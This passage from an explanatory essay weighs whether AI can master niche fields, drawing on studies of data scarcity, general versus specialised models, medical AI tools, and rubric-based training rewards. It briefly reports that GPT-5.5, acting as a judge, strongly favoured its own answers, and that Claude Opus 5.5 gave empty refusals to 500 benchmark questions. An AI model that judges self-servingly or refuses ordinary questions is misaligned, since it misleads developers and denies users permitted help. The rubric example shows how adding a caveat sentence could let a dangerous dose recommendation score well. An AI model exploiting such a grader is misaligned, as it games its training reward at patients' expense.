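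Researchers have also tested whether a model can translate a language from reference books. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes a well-known 2024 project that put a grammar book of Kalamang, a Papuan language, into the prompt of a Gemini model. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same kind of task, with prompts that contain dictionary entries, example translations and grammar passages for endangered languages such as Kalamang and Ulwa. If a model can learn the general skill of translating from a grammar book, developers won't need much training text in each language, though they will still need a grammar book that someone has already written.

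### Expertise that nobody wrote down

Many jobs have no equivalent of the grammar book. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why human workers are valuable, which is that a new employee can learn such tasks from practice and a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and in his view it isn't worth building a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory.

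Patel's argument rests on anecdotes and groups unwritten knowledge with knowledge that is written but private. A company's old emails, manuals and chat logs are absent from pretraining, but the company can give a model access to them. The same is true of a laboratory's past slides if somebody recorded what each dot turned out to be. Longer prompts and better search should make these private records steadily more useful. These improvements help much less with the research-finance job Toner described, where part of the skill is knowing whom to call for an exception.

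Companies could also start recording what their experts do. This would turn some unwritten expertise into data, but it takes time, and someone has to think it is worth the effort.

### Few experts and small markets

AI developers already pay for much of this work in large fields. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the improvement on benchmarks to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and model answers. Small fields have fewer experts to hire, and AI is less able to help with the work in them. When Giagnorio and colleagues translated their test problems into Gleam and MoonBit, they had ChatGPT write the first drafts, but its drafts of the automatic tests needed major fixes because it had little knowledge of either language. The creator of Gleam checked a sample of 50 problems, but the researchers had no such check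 for MoonBit.

Training tasks also cost about the same to make however many people will use the result. If a good set of tasks costs $2 million, that is 10 cents per person in a field of 20 million practitioners and $10,000 per person in a field of 200. Sharma and Chopra chose esoteric languages partly because developers have no commercial reason to train models on them.

AI developers don't always invest most in the human languages with the most data. Korean and Arabic each have a smaller share of Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues put them in the top tier because every major developer trains and tests models on them specifically. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but is in the bottom tier, because much of the Philippine internet is in English. Developers' choices also affect what users pay. Companies charge by the token, and because they split text into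 tokens differently, the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one developer as with another.

Lack of investment is the least likely of the four causes to last. Building training tasks should cost less as models can do more of the work, which would make smaller fields worth the investment. Developers can still put off a field for a long time if they always have something more profitable to do.

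### How much a model learns from each example

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. It largely determines whether scarce data only delays AI or stops it from becoming competent. If a learner needs N examples and a field produces r new ones a year, collecting enough takes about N/r years.

Suppose a customs official becomes competent after studying 50 rulings and a model needs 1,000 times as many. Those 50,000 examples would take 18 days to accumulate in a field that produces a million cases a year, but 1,250 years in a country that issues 40 rulings a year. If the number of examples the model needs halves every year, it will need only about 49 after ten years, so the shortage will only have delayed it. If the number never falls, the model will not become competent this way within a useful time.

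The factor of 1,000 comes from a reader's comment on Patel's essay and is only a guess. The reader argues that AI could still learn many jobs faster than people do, because tens of thousands of copies could work at once and pool their experience. This is plausible for consulting, where there are plenty of clients. The reader concedes that it fails for a skill such as winning a war, because there aren't 1,000 different wars for 1,000 copies to learn from.

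Some evidence suggests that larger models learn more from the same amount of data. The BLOOM models all trained on the same collection of text, yet the largest was more than four times as accurate as the smallest on the best-documented questions. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, similarly found that larger models needed fewer training steps to get the most out of specialised legal text. Training methods matter too. Agashe and colleagues helped their model learn Q with worked examples from a bank of only 50 programs, although the model had already received extra pretraining on Q and also practised on 542 problems with automatic tests.

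Even so, learning through training seems to take far more material than a person needs. Giagnorio and colleagues further pretrained two models on about 28 million tokens of Gleam, making five passes through the data. The models then solved only around 15% of the hard tasks, or just over 25% when the researchers also transferred instruction-following ability from another model. Gleam's official documentation is about 100,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a novel, and an experienced programmer could start writing useful programs after reading part of it.

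By comparison, GPT-5.4 became nearly perfect in four strange languages within one working session each. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and may have seen some of these languages in training. It still suggests that models learn far more from each example when they read and experiment during a task than when developers train them on the same kind of material. If so, poor sample efficiency in training matters less than it seems, at least for fields with written sources.

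Agents can also keep some of what they learn without retraining. The best agents in Sharma and colleagues' experiment saved helper programs and reused them on later problems. An AI agent working on customs disputes could keep notes on past disputes in the same way, but without a quick way to check them, it would save its misreadings along with its insights and might rely on both until a court ruled.

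## Do general models overtake specialised systems?

A hospital or a law firm can buy an AI system built for its own field, or it can use a general model and wait for a better one. One view is that general models will eventually win in every field, so waiting will prove worthwhile. The best-known support for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

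His reason is the falling cost of computing. Researchers who build human knowledge into a system often get a quick improvement, and the system can lead for a few years. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built system.

### From general methods to general models

The full argument that general models will win everywhere needs several more steps than Sutton's essay provides:

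1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. Methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
3. General models come from such methods, and developers spend far more computing power on them than on specialised systems.
4. Much of what a general model learns in large fields carries over to small ones.
5. As general models improve, this eventually outweighs whatever a specialised system gains from its field's own data, tools and training.
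6. General models will therefore beat specialised systems in every niche.

Sutton argues that computing gets cheaper and that the methods able to exploit it win. This does not establish that one general model will beat a specialised system in every field, because a specialised system can also use a general method. The computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which is a general method, but it could only play chess and, as Sutton notes, ran on special hardware and software. Sutton also advises building in only "meta-methods", which find the complexity of the world for themselves. A developer could follow this advice and still train a separate model for each field.

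DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems Sutton's lesson applies to. Scarce data is a good reason to ask. A chess program can play as many practice games as its computing power allows, because the rules determine who won, but cheaper computing doesn't increase the number of customs rulings that a small country issues.

Researchers study how much of a model's ability carries over between fields by training it on one task and testing it on another. To find out whether this transfer helps more than specialisation, they can compare general and specialised systems directly.

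### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and they earn partial credit for solving easier versions, called subtasks.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system built for the International Olympiad in Informatics with a later general model. OpenAI made the specialised system, o1-ioi, by training the general model o1 further on programming and designing a procedure for choosing its submissions. For each subtask, the system wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It then grouped programs with matching outputs and used a scoring formula to choose which to submit.

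At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next general model, o3, without o1-ioi's elaborate procedure. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

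Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show how much each step added:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with further programming training | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the complete procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and most of the gain came from the procedure for testing and choosing programs. The next general model was 1,051 points above o1. It had also learned to do some of the checking itself, and on hard problems it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of the faster program intended for submission.

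The comparison was not controlled, because OpenAI also gave o3 more reinforcement learning and newer training data. It is still good evidence that a general model can learn a strategy that engineers previously had to write by hand, as general models also did in olympiad mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about fields that developers of general models have neglected, since they work intensively on programming.

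Contest-specific work still helped a year and a half later. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two of NVIDIA's general models, the small Nemotron-3-Nano and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra. They collected 22,000 past problems, had another company's general model write solutions with its reasoning, and trained the Nemotron models to imitate them. They then also trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning.

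They also built a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The contest's judge returns a score for each subtask, and the model uses those scores to write the next batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. The results on the 2025 olympiad, where gold required 438.3 points, were:

| Set-up | Smaller model | Larger model |
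|---|---|---|
| General model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After contest training, one attempt | 291 | 304 |
| After contest training, with GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Contest training let the smaller model overtake the untuned larger one. Extra attempts did not replace this training. With 200 attempts per problem, the smaller model scored 272 without contest training and 461 with it.

Stronger general models still scored higher when every model had one attempt. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored about 396, while Ficek and colleagues' larger specialised model scored about 356 after training on solutions written by GLM-5.2. The main results do not include GLM-5.2 running inside GenCorrect, which would have been the best test of whether contest training still adds anything to the strongest available model.

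At the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA's system worked on the problems during the contest and scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system used up to 760 high-end processors, and the organisers neither supervised the run nor included it in the official ranking. For this contest, the team enlarged GenCorrect's fifth and last round from 200 programs to 1,000. The system ran all the programs on test inputs written by the model to choose which ten to submit, much as o1-ioi had done.

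In five later runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure, the contest-trained model averaged 521.72, with scores ranging from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was about 14 points above that average but within the range, and one run is not enough to tell whether, or how much, the changes for the contest helped. The team did not report a 2026 score for the untuned model, so the total benefit of specialisation that year is unknown.

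GenCorrect works well partly because the olympiad's judge gives detailed feedback. At the world finals of a university contest, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the larger model went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to solving 9.6, and then stopped improving. A customs lawyer who waits two years for a tribunal's decision would gain far less from a similar procedure.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

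Medicine has no way to score every answer within seconds, and researchers disagree about whether general or specialised systems are ahead. OpenEvidence is a specialised AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and its maker says about 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is a competing tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that three general models beat both clinical tools on 1,000 test questions. Half came from MedQA, which contains medical licensing exam questions, and half from HealthBench, which contains realistic health conversations that AI graders score with rubrics. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer general models and a third test.

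The journal's *Peer Review File* shows why the study changed. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, that the only grader was an OpenAI model, and that another OpenAI model scored highest. Both benchmarks were public, so the general models might have seen the questions in training. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general models through an API, and this difference can affect the length and format of answers.

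Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. They also took 100 questions that clinicians had asked an in-house GPT system at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, and had 12 physicians score the answers without knowing which system wrote them. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the published scores for the first two tests, and the review file gives those for the third:

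| Test | Grader | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answer key | Up to 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| HealthBench | Three AI models | 77.0–88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| Real clinical questions | 12 physicians, scoring from 1 to 4 | 3.52–3.62 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's free AI summaries scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools. But OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its problem was communication more than knowledge. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented claims.

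The reviewer was only partly satisfied. AI models were still grading AI models on HealthBench, so the reviewer wanted the physicians' scores to be the main evidence. The researchers agreed, and also withdrew a broad claim that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial. Another reviewer pointed out that general models are updated more often, so such comparisons partly measure how new each system is. That seems important here because the team collected OpenEvidence's answers to the two public benchmarks in September 2025, but the published comparison uses general models from around five months later.

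Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In this study, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, again without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

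OpenEvidence led on accuracy with a net score of 24.7 percentage points, which Feng and colleagues calculated as the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. This does not mean that its answers were correct 24.7 points more often. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and called the remaining 40% or so a tie. The net accuracy scores of the other systems were −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's were usually the shorter of the pair, which may explain part of its low score. The other three systems wrote answers of similar length.

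The physicians' evaluations differed in several ways:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, from a hospital's GPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12, with no known matching to their specialties | 149, matched to questions in their specialties |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | Programming interface, June 2026 |
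| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

Each study took its questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system did better. Physicians may use different tools for different questions. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many physicians divide their questions this way, both results could be correct for the questions used.

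Both studies also used HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. OpenEvidence was at least 14 points behind the general models in the first study, yet physicians in the second gave it a net lead of 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies used different samples and grading methods, and OpenEvidence may have improved in the nine months between them. A rubric gives credit only for what its writers thought of in advance, whereas a physician comparing two answers can reward anything useful.

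OpenEvidence's involvement in the second study is a serious weakness. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Among physicians without accounts, OpenEvidence still led, but by less. However, the researchers were independent of the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions and answers.

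The first study has also faced accusations of bias. OpenEvidence demanded its retraction and said it had earlier refused the NYU team's request for access to OpenEvidence to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its interests properly.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either kind of system in medicine. OpenEvidence had no measured advantage on exam questions, while the general models' advantage on real questions may depend on who asks them and how the answers look. Both studies also measured physicians' opinions of the answers, which takes less time than measuring whether patients do better. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

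### AI judges and physicians

Feng and colleagues also asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but disagreed about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians and −1 means the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges did not help, giving a score of −0.067.

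These averages are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. Even so, a developer could pick the wrong general model by relying on such judges, and a medical model trained on their verdicts could learn preferences that physicians don't share.

AI judges ranked OpenEvidence first when they compared answers directly, so the use of AI graders is less likely to explain its poor performance on HealthBench in the first study. The rubrics, the age of OpenEvidence's answers and the way the team collected them are more plausible explanations.

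### Specialised training and model size

OpenEvidence has not published its design, so neither medical study can show whether specialised training made a difference. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that openly specialise in science in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Their benchmark, SEE, has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Models must draw conclusions from experimental evidence such as spectra, microscope images and tables.

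The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%. Han and colleagues caution that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training or settings.

Size alone does not explain the specialised models' low scores. All four belong to one family, called Intern, and the counts of wrong answers imply these results:

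| Science-specialised model | Approximate size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 Pro | 1 trillion parameters | 16.3% |
| Intern-S2 Preview-35B | 35 billion | 22.0% |
| Intern-S2 Preview-397B | 397 billion | 29.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 397 billion | 32.8% |

The largest model did worst, and the two models of equal size differed by nearly four points. Size seems to matter within one generation, since the larger preview model scored seven points higher than the smaller one. But the newer models did better than the older one regardless of size, so training probably matters at least as much.

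Training could also explain much of the difference between the general and specialised groups. Several general models also ran at their highest reasoning effort, while at least three Intern models used default settings. But the scoring of refusals favoured the specialised group, because Han and colleagues counted them as wrong and Claude Opus 5.5 gave empty refusals to 500 questions. SEE included only one specialised family, so it shows that the available scientific models are behind, but can't show that scientific training is useless.

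Such training might do harm by leading models to rely on familiar science instead of what an image shows. This kind of mistake made up about 40% of classified errors for three of the four Intern models, compared with a median of 21.5% across all 28 models. AI models classified the errors, and experts then reviewed the classifications.

A fairer test compares a general model with a specialised version of the same size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had trained further on medical text. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When asked whether a word was specialised in its context, the general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would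 give 50%. The medical model tended to treat ordinary words in clinical notes as jargon, and it was overconfident.

This was one small model with one kind of medical training, and other medical models have done better. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general Gemma models. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks, and its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A larger MedGemma often came second in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, although the other medical models did no better than several general ones. Specialisation can therefore be worthwhile for a hospital that needs a cheap model for one task, even if the largest general models eventually do it better.

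### A general model alone, or with a field's own data and tools

The evidence doesn't yet show that general models with no special help beat every specialised system. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models on questions from its own users, even though the general models had web search. NVIDIA raised its general models' olympiad scores by hundreds of points with contest training and tools.

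The case is much stronger if "dominate" means that the best system in nearly every field will have a general model at its core. NVIDIA started from general models and used other general models as teachers. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers described OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI as large language models "at their core". These systems compete with general models but also benefit when those models improve.

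General models seem likely to absorb some kinds of specialisation sooner than others. OpenAI's engineers wrote a strategy for o1-ioi, and o3 learned to do without it. But a better model can't work out on its own what verdict a contest judge would give a program, or what an unpublished ruling contains. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources. Its selection of medical literature may explain this lead by giving it an advantage that web search does not, though the study did not test OpenEvidence without that selection.

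SEE offers some indirect support. Han and colleagues gave 11 models web search and gave all but one of them a tool for running code. The exception, Gemini 4 Argon, raised its score from 54.9% to 56.1%, while the weaker Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%. If stronger models generally need ordinary tools less, the help they still need will increasingly be data and feedback that only the field can supply. None of the models had a specialised scientific database, so SEE did not test how much one would add.

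This suggests that a model trained specifically on a small country's customs law would soon be out of date, but a complete, searchable archive of the country's rulings would make each new general model more useful. The lag may then depend largely on how soon the customs authority publishes its rulings.

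## Can training reach tasks that are hard to check?

A complete archive of customs rulings would give a model facts it now lacks, but nobody could quickly check whether its advice on a new case was right. Whether training can overcome this depends on two questions Toner posed in 2025: how far progress on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other tasks, and which hard problems besides mathematics and programming developers can grade automatically.

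She argued that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of the answers is quite favourable. She guessed that developers would find ways to grade work automatically in a few more fields, covering a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She also guessed that the resulting models would be general enough to learn many other fields from small, hand-made sets of examples, which could mean hundreds or thousands per field.

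She was unsure how broad each of those fields would be. One set of examples might cover everything a personal assistant does, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. This matters a great deal for niche fields, because narrow sets would require experts from each one.

### Spillover from mathematics

Commercial products seldom show how far skills learned in mathematics and code spread to other tasks. Toner's example is OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It does well at a task outside mathematics and code, but OpenAI trained it on purpose-built browsing tasks, so its success could come from spillover, a new way of grading, or both.

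Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured spillover directly. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For each model they calculated a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

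The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the score before training, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 0.25. An index of 50 means that the relative gain on the other tasks was half the relative gain on mathematics. A negative index means that scores on the other tasks fell.

Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions word by word. Because released models differ in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and the other learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

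| Average score | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved mathematics and other reasoning. On the simpler tasks, reinforcement learning raised the score, but supervised fine-tuning cut it by more than half. After reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for simpler tasks. After fine-tuning, it was 68.6 for other reasoning and −41.2 for simpler tasks.

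The signs of these indices are more informative than their sizes. Relative gains are very large on any benchmark where the model started near zero. One planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, accounts for most of the 79.6, which would be about 15 without it. A single test also accounts for most of the 29.3, which would otherwise be about 5. Mathematics training did help on other tasks, but on most benchmarks it helped much less than the headline index suggests.

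Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much else each one changes in the model. Fine-tuning pushes the model to adopt another model's wording throughout, even where the wording doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it mostly makes some of its existing habits more common. To test this, they counted the places where the original model would have ranked the chosen words differently. In a resignation email, they found 14 such places for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 158 for the fine-tuned one, which had filled its reasoning with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", as it would for an olympiad problem.

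A second measure fits the explanation less well. On the simpler tasks, the models' internal representations shifted by almost the same amount, 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning, although one model improved and the other collapsed. The drift in wording may be a symptom of the damage as well as a cause. Still, the experiment is a reason not to infer a limit from one model's failure to generalise, since a different training method, given the same problems, produced the opposite result.

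Every benchmark that Huan and colleagues used, including those for simpler tasks, has an answer key or an automatic test. They therefore measured how skills spread from one kind of checkable task to another. They did not test whether skills also spread to work that nobody can check this way.

### Questions and rewards

A request for advice or an explanation has many acceptable answers, so developers usually train conversation with a reward model, which learns from human preferences how to score answers. A maths-trained model and a chat-trained model therefore differ in both the questions they were trained on and how their answers were rewarded. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

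The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions each, using the same learning algorithm. The questions came from mathematics competitions, a broad collection of web questions with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. A checker rewarded some copies for matching the known answer. For others, a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a known answer.

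The researchers tested conversation with AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares each response with one from a fixed reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length. MATH500 is a set of math competition problems.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
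| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training a model on mathematics with a checker raised its conversation score by 25.6 points, although the training included no conversation. Chat training raised the score by 56.9 points, so transfer from maths produced about 45% of that gain. The maths-trained model's shortfall doesn't seem to come from weaker reasoning, because the two models scored almost equally on MATH500.

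More checkable questions probably wouldn't have helped. Another team trained a model of the same size on 46 times as many web questions, also with a checker, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The apparent plateau comes from the training method, since the same base model scored far higher when trained with the reward model and chat requests.

The reward model added only 4.4 points when the questions were all mathematics, compared with 12.7 on web questions. Correct answers to a competition problem differ little in quality, so rewarding overall quality helps little. The trained model improved most when the questions were open-ended and the reward covered the whole answer.

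Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. Chat training, which used no answer keys, improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise some correct reasoning. Another possible reason is that training mainly brought out skills the base model already had. The first 1,000 chat requests produced nearly two-thirds of the eventual gain on MATH500. On AIME, a harder mathematics exam, the model trained with a checker scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Similar scores on MATH500 are therefore weak evidence that a leading laboratory could do without checkers.

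The pattern held in several tests. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after mathematics training and 63.6 after chat training. When a different AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the original answers, the scores dropped to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training, so the order stayed the same. The drop is large enough that 61.2 shouldn't be treated as an absolute measure of conversation quality.

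Developers can also combine the methods. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second scored 83.2 on MATH500, higher than with either kind of training alone, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. Partial transfer is less of a problem if developers can add the missing training afterwards. This is easy for chat because almost anyone can say which of two replies they prefer.

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards and answered in a single turn, without the extended reasoning, tools or long projects that expert work involves. Amodei's claim that skills spread substantially is about models hundreds of times larger, which were trained on far more material and might transfer more of what they learn. The two model sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters, are too close together to show a trend with size.

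Chat benchmarks also measure whether people would like an answer, which is easier to check than whether it is correct. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and the AI judge is meant to reproduce them, so the training and the test reward similar things. That is reasonable for everyday conversation, where the main goal is to satisfy the reader. But even a score of 100 on AlpacaEval wouldn't show how often a model's legal opinions were right.

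### Grading with AI judges

On her other question, Toner expected developers to rely heavily on AI judges. An AI judge can assess almost anything, but its verdict may not match what the developer cares about. She compares using one to having a manager review work they couldn't have done themselves. Toner calls herself a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Researchers call this difference between producing work and judging it the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is wide, a model can usefully grade work as good as or better than its own.

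Developers now choose a grading method to suit the type of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes grading logic and code with fixed rules and checking science and mathematics answers with another model. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reasoning model estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response.

A preference-based grader can judge quality only as well as the people it learned from. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes an attempt to train models to write like experts, points out that non-expert raters cannot certify expert quality or anything better. It adds that preference-based graders tend to reward longer answers. A small field may also have too few experts to compare thousands of pairs of answers.

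The main alternative is to use rubrics, weighted lists of criteria that allow one expert's work to be used to grade many attempts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational assessment. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge checks whether an answer meets each one and never has to decide how good the answer is overall.

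### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this to medicine and science. Their method has four steps:

1. **Write the criteria.** For each question, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. **Judge the attempts.** The model in training writes 16 answers, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
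3. **Calculate the score.** A formula combines the verdicts into one number between 0 and 1.
4. **Update the model.** Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, using the same group comparison as in RLVR.

The formula is:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the final answer is correct.

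One of their questions concerns a man with dangerously acidic blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical dose), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 at first. Suppose that answer A recommends the entire 780 mEq, and answer B recommends 150 and explains why but leaves out the calculation. Using the criteria from the dataset, slightly shortened:

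| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows that the calculation gives 780 mEq, then notes the lower safe dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | Yes | No |
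| Says that the readings indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the pitfall of not mentioning the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A earns 2.0, for a score of 0.38, and answer B earns 2.9, for a score of 0.55. Training would move the model towards B, as a doctor would want, even though neither answer is complete.

A weakness of adding up points is that good presentation can make up for a dangerous recommendation. In the example, if A adds one sentence saying that rapid correction carries risks, it earns another 0.9 and ties with B, although it still recommends the full dose. If a careless judge also accepts A's calculation for the fourth criterion, overlooking the missing safe dose, A scores 0.68 and wins.

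### What the first rubric-trained models gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions in each field. For comparison, they trained others with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method did up to 31% better than this on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative improvements, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

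The best method showed the judge all the criteria and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This might have given the judge some freedom to penalise an answer like A. The method's advantage was small when the competing judge could see the reference answer, so much of the benefit may come from giving the judge expert knowledge in some form.

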